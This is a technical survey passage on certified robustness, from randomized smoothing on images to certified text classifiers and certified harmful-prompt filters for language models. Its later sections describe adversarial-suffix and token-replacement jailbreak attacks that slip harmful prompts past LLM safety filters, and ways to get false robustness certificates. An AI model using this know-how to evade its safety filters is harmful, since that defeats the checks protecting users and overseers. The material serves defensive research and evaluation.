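Covering a change of 1/255 in every pixel value of an ImageNet image requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. A common test for defences allows changes of up to 8/255, which requires a radius of 12.2 on ImageNet and 1.74 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. The diffusion method with σ = 1 certifies 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of about 1.74. On ImageNet, a label with 90% of the votes would need noise with σ = 9.5 to be certified at a radius of 12.2, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

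Three groups showed in 2020 that other noise does not solve the problem, although Gaussian noise is a plausible cause because its guarantee is about ℓ2.

- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise which protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes must grow with √d on almost all pixels.
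- Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identical across pixels. For a wide class of such distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
- Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out the best noise for several norms and reached a similar limit for ℓ∞ whenever the certificate uses only the label probabilities.

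Each value in a noisy image gives an observer a faint clue about whether the image is the original or the altered one. If the noise is independent across values, d equally strong clues together are √d times as strong as one, so the noise on each value has to be √d times as strong to hide them. A certificate that assumes nothing about the base classifier has to allow for a classifier that combines all the clues perfectly.

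Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise, so sharper photographs are not always harder to protect. If a camera doubles the width and height of a picture, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. It can then tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ guarantee per pixel stays as small as it was.

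Defences without certificates can do better against ℓ∞ attacks. Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP on CIFAR-10 with a network trained on such attacks. At an attack size of 0.01, PixelDP was 69% accurate and the other network 77%. At 0.06, their accuracies fell to 0% and 22%. Interval bound propagation, which traces the possible range of every value through the network, gives ℓ∞ certificates directly, but Cullen and colleagues note that it takes too much time and memory for complex networks and large images. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing aims to reduce the factor √d by masking parts of the image.

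### When the arithmetic breaks the proof

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Privacy researchers learned in 2012 that this can break a privacy guarantee. Suppose a clinic adds Laplace noise to a count that is either 36 or 37. The noise generator can return only finitely many values, and the computer rounds the sum, so some outputs can arise from 37 but not from 36. Anyone who sees such an output knows the count is 37, whatever ε the clinic chose.

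Smoothing has the same weakness, because the last digits of a noisy pixel value can reveal its value before the noise was added. A base classifier that reads those digits can treat the original and the altered image differently. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. The same method also gave them false certificates on CIFAR-10. For images whose pixels take a fixed set of values, as in ordinary image files, they fixed the problem by sampling the noise differently. The corrected procedure runs at about the same speed and gave very similar radii for the classifiers they tested.

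A network trained only to recognise dogs is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its input. The danger is greater when the model comes from someone who wants it to look robust.

Certification methods that don't use noise can fail too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a published program that certifies Lipschitz networks. One follows inevitably from floating-point arithmetic. Another was a bug in how the program calculated the Lipschitz constant for models with small weights. An attacker who chose a model's initial weights could use this bug to make the program certify fragile predictions, even if somebody else then trained the model for robustness. The paper's own certifier avoids floating-point numbers and has a machine-checked proof that rules out all three flaws.

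Cullen and colleagues recommend the same discipline for certified defences in general. They suggest following the example of OpenDP, whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. They say most certification software is still research code.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, even if the code is correct. Their main objection concerns what a user can conclude from a certificate in practice. Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that has already been attacked, and an adversarial example can also have a certificate.

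Suppose a picture of a dog has a certified radius of 0.5. An attacker changes it by 2, and the classifier calls the result a cat, with a certified radius of 0.3. The second certificate is valid, because no change of up to 0.3 to the altered picture will change the answer "cat", but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

This objection is right about detection, but a certificate on the received image still rules out small changes as the cause of its label. If every image within 0.3 of the received one is labelled "cat", an original within that distance would have been labelled "cat" too. An attack that changed the label to "cat" must therefore have altered the image by more than 0.3. Someone who knows that attackers cannot change an image by more than the certified radius can conclude that no attack caused the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers with a known limit. But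 the limit has to come from knowledge of the attacker's situation, and an attacker who controls the whole image file has no such limit.

Attackers can also choose changes that the norm measures poorly. A black-to-white patch of 300 pixels has an ℓ2 size of 30, far larger than any radius reported above. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations either.

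Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that certification gives. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues accepted only predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.05. This covered a little over 60% of the images, and 93.9% of the accepted predictions were correct. Under ℓ2 attacks of up to 1.1, the accepted predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those of an adversarially trained network that was scored on every image. The remaining images, nearly four in ten, need another check, perhaps by a person. An attacker could overwhelm the people doing these checks by pushing enough images close to a decision boundary, without changing any label.

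Publishing the radius can help an attacker, who then knows that every smaller change will fail and can start with larger ones. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only trusted users should see certificates. This is sensible for a service that answers anonymous queries, but it gives limited protection when the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute the radius.

Supporters of certification had already answered some of these criticisms. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm-limited attackers as a useful model in both theory and practice, and values certificates because they end the cycle of new attacks breaking each defence. It also argues that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict, because under mild assumptions about the data, some Lipschitz-bounded function is perfectly accurate and robust. This gives researchers a reason to keep looking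 for such a function, but not a method for finding it. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt that Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 classifies only 41% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" may lead people to drop other precautions. They compare this with privacy promises that companies use as advertising. The worry is plausible, though the comparison is not evidence that anyone has relaxed their security because of a robustness certificate. Their more practical complaint is that a radius means little by itself. A certified radius of 2 may be impressive on one dataset, while on another every image of every class may lie within 2 of the image being certified. To judge whether a radius is large, a user would need to know how far apart genuine images are.

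## Does the argument carry over to text classifiers?

The proof behind PixelDP uses nothing specific to images. If a randomised text classifier satisfies the privacy inequality for neighbouring texts, the same lead for the top label gives a robustness certificate. The difficulties are deciding which texts count as neighbours and finding random changes to words that hide the difference between them.

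### What counts as a small change

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. However, networks turn each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that places words with similar uses near each other, and a designer can add noise to those numbers. But words cluster unevenly in that space. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020), a study of models trained on text altered by private word replacement, points out that strong noise tends to swap words in crowded regions for dissimilar ones.

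Most text certificates therefore start from a list of allowed edits, usually synonym substitutions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, built their list from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space designed to keep antonyms apart. They dropped neighbours beyond a distance limit and used a language model to exclude replacements that made no sense in context. A typical review in IMDB, a standard set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, still had 10^31 allowed versions. An ordinarily trained model was 8% accurate when an attacker chose among them. Training on randomly altered reviews raised this to 35%, and training with interval bound propagation raised it to 75%.

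With such a list, the natural measure of an attack's size is the number of words it replaces. This is the Hamming distance, which compares two texts position by position and corresponds to the ℓ0 distance for images.

### Several words at once

Suppose every word belongs to a group of four interchangeable words. A randomised classifier redraws each word of a review before classifying it, keeping the original with probability 31% and picking each of the other three with probability 23%. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.3, so the classifier is private with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0 when one word changes. By group privacy, ε is 0.3k when k words change.

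If the average scores are 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", PixelDP's robustness condition requires 0.9 > e^(0.6k) × 0.1, which holds for k up to 3.66.

- After three substitutions, "positive" keeps at least 0.9 ÷ 2.46 = 0.37, and "negative" reaches at most 0.1 × 2.46 = 0.25.
- After four, the limits are 0.27 and 0.33, so the proof no longer rules out a change of label.

The condition therefore certifies at most three substitutions. As with images, applying the privacy inequality to the outcome "not positive" gives a stronger guarantee. That outcome has probability 0.1, which can rise to at most 0.45 after five substitutions but could reach 0.60 after six, so the same noise protects against five. The noise is heavy, however, replacing more than two thirds of the words before the classifier sees the text.

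### How WordDP works

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, treated the sentence as the database and its words as the records. Their defence, WordDP, avoids group privacy by fixing an attack size of L words in advance and choosing one ε for the whole attack. Since the output of the random step is a sentence and not a number, they used the exponential mechanism:

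1. List every sentence that differs from the input X by at most L listed substitutions.
2. Run the base classifier on each candidate and measure how much its scores differ from those for X. If the difference is c, between 0 and 1, the candidate's utility is e^(−c). Utilities lie between 0.37 and 1, so the sensitivity is 0.63.
3. Pick one candidate with probability proportional to e^(ε × utility ÷ (2 × 0.63)).
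4. Return the base classifier's scores for the chosen sentence. Repeat the draw and average the scores.

Candidates that barely affect the scores are only slightly more likely than the others. At ε = 1, the most likely sentence is at most 1.65 times as likely as the least likely one.

The certificate is PixelDP's condition with δ = 0, and it is meant to cover every substitution of up to L words. With two possible labels, average scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet the condition for any ε below 1.10. At ε = 1.5, the top label needs an average score above 0.95, and Wang and colleagues found that almost no IMDB review met the condition.

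The exact mechanism is far too slow because it has to run the classifier on every candidate. For L = 3 and a review of 270 words, there are 3.2 million ways to choose the three words, before counting their synonyms. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate the mechanism by drawing n candidates uniformly, multiplying each one's scores by the weight e^(ε × utility ÷ (2 × 0.63)), and adding up the results. This takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, including one for the original sentence.

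### Does the proof cover the method?

The published proof does not establish the certificate for either the simulated mechanism or the exact one. The main problem is that the privacy proof for the exponential mechanism assumes that neighbouring inputs have the same list of possible outputs. A deployed classifier builds its list from the sentence it receives, so an altered sentence gets a different list.

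Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with one synonym, and L is 1. The base classifier outputs "positive" on this sentence and its ten one-word variants, and "negative" on every sentence further away. All eleven candidates are positive, so the sentence gets a certificate for any ε. If an attacker replaces one word, the new candidates are the altered sentence, the original, and nine sentences that differ from the original in two words. Those nine are negative. At ε = 1, "negative" still gets at least 73% of the average score after weighting, so one substitution has changed a certified label.

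The lists coincide if L covers every word and all the words in a synonym group have the same synonyms, which Wang and colleagues assume. But then uniform sampling gives both sentences exactly the same distribution, so the exponential mechanism is unnecessary.

The simulation adds two errors. In the first, the proof converts exact averages into simulated ones by multiplying them by a constant that depends on the sentence, but it uses the same constant for the original and altered sentences. This error is harmless because the constant scales every label's score equally, so it cannot change which label scores highest.

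The other error is in the sampling margin. The proof uses the Hoeffding margin for an average of numbers between 0 and 1, but the simulated score is a sum of n terms with weights that can exceed 1. Dividing by n and widening the margin (by a factor of about 2.2 at ε = 1) would fix this. The error seems to have affected the results. The appendix to *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* reports that 55.1% of IMDB reviews met the condition with only ten draws, at L = 9 and ε = 1. With ten draws, two labels and 95% confidence, even the unwidened margin is 0.47, so a review with a perfect score could not pass.

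### What WordDP achieved in tests

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB and on AG News, a set of short news items on four topics. Their base classifier, a small LSTM (a network that reads one word at a time), was 88.4% accurate on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News. With 1,000 draws, L = 9 and ε = 1, 54.9% of IMDB reviews met the condition, so certified accuracy was at most 54.9%.

They also attacked the texts with PWWS, an algorithm that replaces the words that matter most to the prediction. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 97.2% with WordDP, 72.7% with SAFER (a certified defence from 2020), 82.3% with the best uncertified defence and 17.2% with no defence. But the WordDP figure covers only reviews whose originals had a certificate, while the figures for the uncertified defences cover every attacked review.

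The AG News result is a reason for caution about WordDP's certificates. Among certified texts, WordDP was at best 71.9% accurate after attacks that changed at most L words, although Wang and colleagues put its accuracy on unaltered texts at close to 100%. More than a quarter of the certified labels must therefore have changed, which valid certificates would rule out if the substituted words were on the list. The flaw in the proof may be the cause, or PWWS may have used words that were not on the list. PWWS takes its synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, while Wang and colleagues suggest building the certified list from word embeddings.

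WordDP took 6.25 seconds to certify a text on IMDB and 3.21 seconds on AG News, while SAFER took 230.35 and 96.68 seconds. These times match the claimed speed-up of more than 30 times.

### Sampling synonyms without a privacy proof

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies randomized smoothing by replacing every word of the input with a random word from a set of up to K words (100 by default) linked to it by a chain of synonyms. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8.

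The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. If "good" and "great" share 90 of their 100 words, a word drawn from one set has a 90% chance of being in the other. For several substitutions, let Q be the product of the smallest overlaps among the words an attacker may replace. No label's probability can change by more than 1 − Q, so the top label is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − Q). If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Q must stay above 0.6, which allows four substitutions at 90% overlap and fifty at 99%.

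Ye and colleagues derived this directly, but it is also a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − Q, because every probability changes by at most 1 − Q. Their condition is the same as PixelDP's for those parameters. They also proved that their bound is the best possible from the two probabilities alone.

SAFER can certify whole reviews because many words have exactly the same sampling set as their synonyms. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than K words, they all share one sampling set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the distribution. A larger K makes this more common but also adds words with more distant meanings to the sets. These are the results for a small convolutional network on IMDB when the attacker may replace every word at once.

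| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews (%) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

The best earlier method, interval bound propagation, certified 79.7% with the same kind of network. SAFER's larger advantage is that it works with any classifier. With BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. An undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 91% on unaltered reviews to 20.1% under a substitution attack. Results were much weaker on Amazon product reviews, where SAFER certified 24.9% and interval bound propagation certified 14.0%.

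The overlap calculation also makes SAFER slow, according to Wang and colleagues. But an overlap depends only on the word, so a user can compute the overlaps for the whole vocabulary once and look them up afterwards. Much of WordDP's 30-fold speed-up over SAFER may therefore come from how Wang and colleagues ran SAFER.

### Masking, and the trouble with positions

RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) needs no synonym list. It randomly replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask symbol, many times over, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. If a mask covers every altered word, the original and altered texts become identical. Masking 90 of 100 words at random covers four given words 65% of the time and five 58% of the time. When the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, RanMASK certifies the prediction against any four substitutions, whatever the new words are, but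 the classifier has only ten words to use for each prediction.

RanMASK and SAFER both measure attacks by Hamming distance, which fails when an attacker inserts a word. Adding "honestly" to the front of "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" moves every other word one place to the right. Each of the first nine positions then holds a different word than before, and the tenth has no counterpart in the original. A certificate for four substitutions does not cover this change, although a person would hardly notice it.

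The usual remedy is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In this example, it is 1. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) confirms that edit distance is a proper distance. Hamming distance is still used, however, for instance in *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate for language models.

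### Four kinds of noise for four kinds of edit

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, kept the positions but certified four operations separately, each with its own noise.

- **Substitution.** The method ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and picks close ones more often. The noise follows the staircase distribution, which privacy researchers developed as a more accurate alternative to Laplace noise. The radius adds up ranks, so replacing one word with its fourth-closest synonym costs 4. At the highest noise level, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 certify a total of 80, or twenty such replacements.
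- **Reordering.** The method shuffles words within groups. The radius adds up how far each word moves. Moving the first word of a 50-word text to the end costs 98, because the other 49 words each shift by one place.
- **Insertion.** The method shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, then applies Cohen's formula. The radius measures distance in the embedding space.
- **Deletion.** The method shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words. The radius counts deleted words.

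Randomly shuffling the whole text completely hides its original order, so reordering the input doesn't change the distribution of shuffled texts. The classifier then has to classify the text from its words alone, which has little effect on accuracy for topics and sentiment. BERT's certified accuracy on fully shuffled IMDB reviews was 91.8%, about the same as its 91.5% accuracy without a defence.

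The table gives certified accuracy with BERT at the lowest noise level, in percent. SAFER certifies only substitutions.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | SAFER | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Amazon | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| IMDB | 91.5 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

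Each certified figure comes from 500 texts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The figures also include texts certified at any radius, however small. At the highest noise level, which allows larger radii, certified accuracy for insertion on IMDB falls from 90.8% to 84.0%.

Zhang and colleagues claim that Text-CRS improves on earlier methods by an average of 64 percentage points on texts altered by real attacks. Most of that gain comes from counting SAFER, an earlier method, as 0% on the four attacks that do not use substitution. On the one substitution attack, Text-CRS certifies 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

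The insertion guarantee is the hardest to interpret. With BERT and a radius of 2, it covers about 53% of random insertions if the new word is among the five closest in the embedding space, but only 11% if it is among the fifty closest. An attacker, however, can insert any word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that certificates in embedding space typically don't cover even a single arbitrary edit.

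### Deleting words at random

RS-Del, a 2023 method from the same group, certifies robustness to edits, measured by edit distance, by deleting each element of a sequence independently with probability p. *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text classification with more than two labels. Deletion alone also protects against insertions and substitutions. If an attacker inserts a word, the random deletion removes it with probability p, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as the original after random deletion. If the attacker substitutes a word, the two texts have the same distribution after deletion whenever the old word is deleted from one and the new word from the other.

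To hide r edits from the classifier, all r altered words must be deleted, which happens with probability p^r. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the resulting bound, that no label's probability changes by more than 1 − p^r. In privacy terms, this is again a guarantee with ε = 0, now with δ = 1 − p^r. If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, p^r has to stay above 0.6 to certify the prediction. Deleting 90% of the words therefore certifies any four edits, and deleting 95% certifies any nine.

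Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still make sense. At a deletion rate of 90%, an IMDB review of average length keeps 27 words, while an AG News item keeps only four or five. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate with length. If the average text has 200 words and the base rate is 90%, 20 words remain. AdaptDel would then delete 98% of a 1,000-word text, which also leaves about 20. With the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate for the longer text covers 25 substitutions instead of four.

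When the rate depends on the input, inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and so the rate. Ignoring this change would repeat the mistake that invalidated some image defences with varying noise, so Huang and colleagues derived a new bound that accounts for it. For each possible mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, they look for the base classifier that fits the observed probability and does worst on the altered text. This is a knapsack problem whose items are the possible shortened texts, and a simple greedy procedure gives a valid bound.

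They tested AdaptDel with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on IMDB, Yelp reviews, spam emails and unreliable news. Accuracy on unaltered texts was at most two points below that of RanMASK and CERT-ED, and the average certified radius was more than 50% larger. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to about five more edits, because with 50,000 possible words and a few hundred positions, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

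LipsLev, a 2025 method, certifies robustness to edits without noise by training networks whose output cannot change faster than the edit distance. According to Huang and colleagues, it works only for convolutional networks and gives much lower accuracy and smaller guarantees than random deletion.

### How much depends on the list

Limiting substitutions to a synonym list makes strong results possible. SAFER with BERT tolerates the replacement of every word in a review, and its accuracy is less than four points below that of an undefended model. But the guarantee covers only substitutions on the list. It doesn't cover changing "terrible" to "terrib1e", or using a synonym that the embeddings place too far from the original word. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, though they suggest adding a symbol for unknown words to every synonym set, an approach they call naive.

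A list can also include substitutions that change a text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate whether successful adversarial texts still meant the same as the originals. By its ratings, 73% did, but only 58% of the AG News texts altered by a synonym attack did. If the meaning has changed, the correct answer may have changed too, and a certificate that the classifier's answer stays the same would then guarantee an error.

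Edit distance removes the need for a list but makes this second problem worse. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" are one insertion apart, so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence has to give the second the same label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a substitute for similarity of meaning. A guarantee against a few arbitrary edits is useful for a long spam email, where usually no single word decides the label. But the classifier should not have a certificate for a short review whose label depends on one word, as it often does.

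## What can be certified for language models and for filters that read text and images?

For language models, researchers mostly certify a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful, not the text the model writes. PixelDP's stability bound requires a score with an upper limit, and its robustness condition compares scores across a fixed list of labels, but generated text has no such score or list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a 100-token reply can take about 10^470 forms. Under noise, hardly any reply would occur twice, so none would have the lead over the others that certification requires.

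A designer can avoid this problem by asking a question about the text that has only a few answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three such questions. The first is how harmful the prompt is, which a filter can score from 0 to 1. The second is whether the model will begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many attacks aim for. A proof can show that this is unlikely, but an attacker can aim for another opening. The third is whether each generated reply is safe, which a judge program can decide, and the certificate then covers the probability of "safe". The judge is the most general option, since it could also check code or mathematics, but useful certificates may require extra information about the network, so Chen and colleagues certify the filter.

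A filter certificate usually covers only attacks that make a harmful prompt pass as harmless. Users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful, though a third party who can add text to someone else's prompt might. Designers can therefore let the filter flag prompts on slight evidence, but it will then refuse more harmless ones.

### Erasing parts of the prompt

The earliest of these defences, erase-and-check, uses no noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt. If the attacker may append up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of the versions checked is the original harmful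 prompt, so if the filter recognises that prompt, the defence catches every attack within the 20-token limit.

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues asked Llama 2 to classify the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and it caught 92% of them. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task, caught all 120 of its test prompts. Without erasure, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

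The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. These are the numbers for a 20-token prompt and a budget of six tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

With DistilBERT on one A100 graphics card, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

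Checking more versions also raises the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. When set to guard against up to 20 appended tokens, Llama 2 still passed 97% of harmless prompts, but its accuracy fell faster as the limit grew if the added block could be anywhere. DistilBERT stayed above 98% in both cases, probably because its training included fragments of harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, so real users' prompts might cause more false alarms.

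These filters date from 2023. A newer filter would change the detection rates but not the proof. The proof does not cover an attacker who replaces a word of the original prompt, because no deletion can restore that prompt.

### The worst filter that fits the evidence

Randomized smoothing can protect against replaced tokens. If a filter flags a share p of the noisy copies of a prompt, Chen and colleagues look for the worst filter with that share, meaning the one that flags the smallest share of the attacked prompt's noisy copies. As in AdaptDel, this is a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt. The solver sorts the items by value divided by weight and takes them from the lowest ratio upwards until their total weight reaches p. For Gaussian noise, the same procedure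 reproduces Cohen's bound.

Suppose the noise masks each token with probability 25%, and the filter flags 99% of the noisy copies of a prompt. An attacker then replaces two tokens. Both are masked in 6.25% of the copies, and those copies are equally likely under either prompt. In the other 93.75%, at least one of the two original tokens is visible, so the attacked prompt could not have produced the copy. In the worst case, the filter flags all of that 93.75%, so it is only guaranteed to flag 99% − 93.75% = 5.25% of the attacked prompt's noisy copies. Random deletion at the same rate gives the same bound.

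| Replaced tokens | Copies in which masks cover all of them | Guaranteed flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0 |

A filter that decided by majority could not certify the example above against even one replaced token, so the threshold has to be far lower. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.0046%, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. At that threshold, the filter certifies the example against three replaced tokens.

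Such a low threshold makes false alarms likely. If the underlying filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt, the smoothed filter should flag that prompt. A certified radius for harmful prompts is therefore of little use in judging whether the filter is usable without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Chen and colleagues also used noise that replaces tokens with random ones. When the filter flags the same share of noisy inputs, this noise gives a certificate at least as strong as masking does, although the difference vanishes as the vocabulary grows. They certified a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on AdvBench. They also certified a Llama-3-8B filter against suffixes, for an average of 6.41 tokens.

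In the suffix setting, noise is added only to the part of the input where a suffix could be, so the original request stays readable. This requires identifying where the original text ends, which is possible when an application attaches an untrusted document to its own instructions. When an attacker supplies the complete prompt, the filter has no way to identify that boundary, so erase-and-check tries every possible suffix length.

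Random noise looks much better in attack tests. Chen and colleagues built an attack that targets the complete defended system and ran it on 50 AdvBench prompts. Defences without randomness kept 0% to 2% robustness, while three randomised defences kept 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues doubt the higher figures. A 20-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a question about why the request is dangerous, so a filter could hardly be robust to every such suffix. The randomness probably prevented the search from finding an attack that exists.

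### Guarantees that rest on estimates

Some published certificates for language models depend on assumptions that an attacker can violate. SmoothLLM, a randomised defence, changes random characters in the prompt. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, point out that this rarely holds. They replace the assumption with a probability that the attack still works, estimated from observed attacks. This describes known attacks better, but a new attack may still work after more changes than those attacks could tolerate.

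*CluCERT* (December 2025) certifies classifications by models that the user can reach only through an API. It works in four steps.

1. A language model shortens the input to its most important words.
2. The method hides random words and fills the gaps with similar ones, 1,000 times over.
3. It groups the results by meaning and keeps the largest group.
4. The model classifies each remaining text, and a majority vote decides.

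With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (short film-review sentences), 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened inputs. GSM8K fits the framework because the model returns only a final number, which the method can treat as a label.

These radii are estimates. They count changes to the shortened text, but one changed word in the original may lead the language model to keep different words. The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once the noise hides the words in which they differ. This assumption fails if the method replaces a hidden word with a synonym, because the synonym reveals something about the word. The certificate also multiplies the effect of an attack by a stability factor. The method estimates this factor by assuming that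 the model's prediction does not depend on whether the noise hides the altered words, but an attacker would choose words for which it does.

### When text and image are harmful only together

A filter for memes has to read the caption and the picture together, because two harmless parts can combine into an insult, such as the caption "Look how many people love you" on a photograph of an empty desert. Delattre and colleagues certify such filters against an attacker who changes both the text and the image. They add random tokens to the text and Gaussian noise to the image.

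Separate certificates for the text and the image do not cover attacks that change both. Suppose a filter decides by majority and flags 90% of the noisy copies of a meme as unsafe. The text noise hides an altered caption word 70% of the time, so changing one word can lower the flagged share to 60% at worst. An image change of 1.03σ can also lower it to 60%. The filter still flags the meme after either change alone, but the two together can lower the share to 36%. Each certificate assumes that the other part of the meme stays the same, so both rely on the same margin above 50%.

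Privacy composition can bound the joint effect. The text noise has ε = 0 and δ = 0.3. Adding these to the best (ε, δ) pair for the image noise guarantees a flagged share of at least 30%. Composing the full f-DP trade-off curves raises this guarantee to 36%, the exact worst case for these two kinds of noise.

Delattre and colleagues derive the exact value directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each noisy meme, they multiply two likelihood ratios, one for the text and one for the image. Each ratio is the probability of the noisy version after the attack divided by its probability before. The worst filter flags the memes with the lowest products rather than applying separate limits to text and image, because a high ratio in one can offset a low ratio in the other.

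Let z be a noisy text, γ(z) its likelihood ratio, and r the length of the image change. For a threshold t on the product, define

c(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · (ln t − ln γ(z)).

The certificate uses the value of t for which the average of Φ(c(z)) over noisy copies of the original text equals p. The lowest possible flagged share after the attack is then the average of Φ(c(z) − r/σ) over noisy copies of the altered text.

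In the example, the altered word stays visible in 30% of the original's copies. The attacked caption cannot produce those copies, so γ is 0 and Φ(c) is 1. In the other 70%, the word is hidden and γ is 1. The first average gives 0.3 + 0.7 × Φ(c) = 0.9, so Φ(c) is 0.857 and c is 1.07. After the attack, the word is still hidden in 70% of copies, and the flagged share is 0.7 × Φ(1.07 − 1.03) = 0.36.

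The Gaussian noise also simplifies the calculation. Text noise alone produces a limited set of likelihood ratios, so the worst filter may have to flag only some of the copies that share a ratio. The image's ratio varies continuously, which breaks these ties, so exactly one threshold fits.

### Certified values for memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVAGuard, a safety filter that reads text and images. From the Hateful Memes dataset, they selected 400 examples in which the filter classified the text and image as safe separately but unsafe together. They averaged the results over about 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, so the averages exclude memes for which every method failed.

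| Noise added to | Average image radius (ℓ2) | Average appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

In the last row, 3.76 is the image radius when the attacker appends one token, so the row does not show that a typical meme withstands both changes at full size. With three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, the certified share was 38% at σ = 0.5. If the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the caption, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Changing one or two words often makes a hateful caption harmless, and random noise can do the same. The filter recognised only about a third of the unsafe memes when noise replaced a quarter of all caption tokens, but more than 90% when the noise was confined to the suffix.

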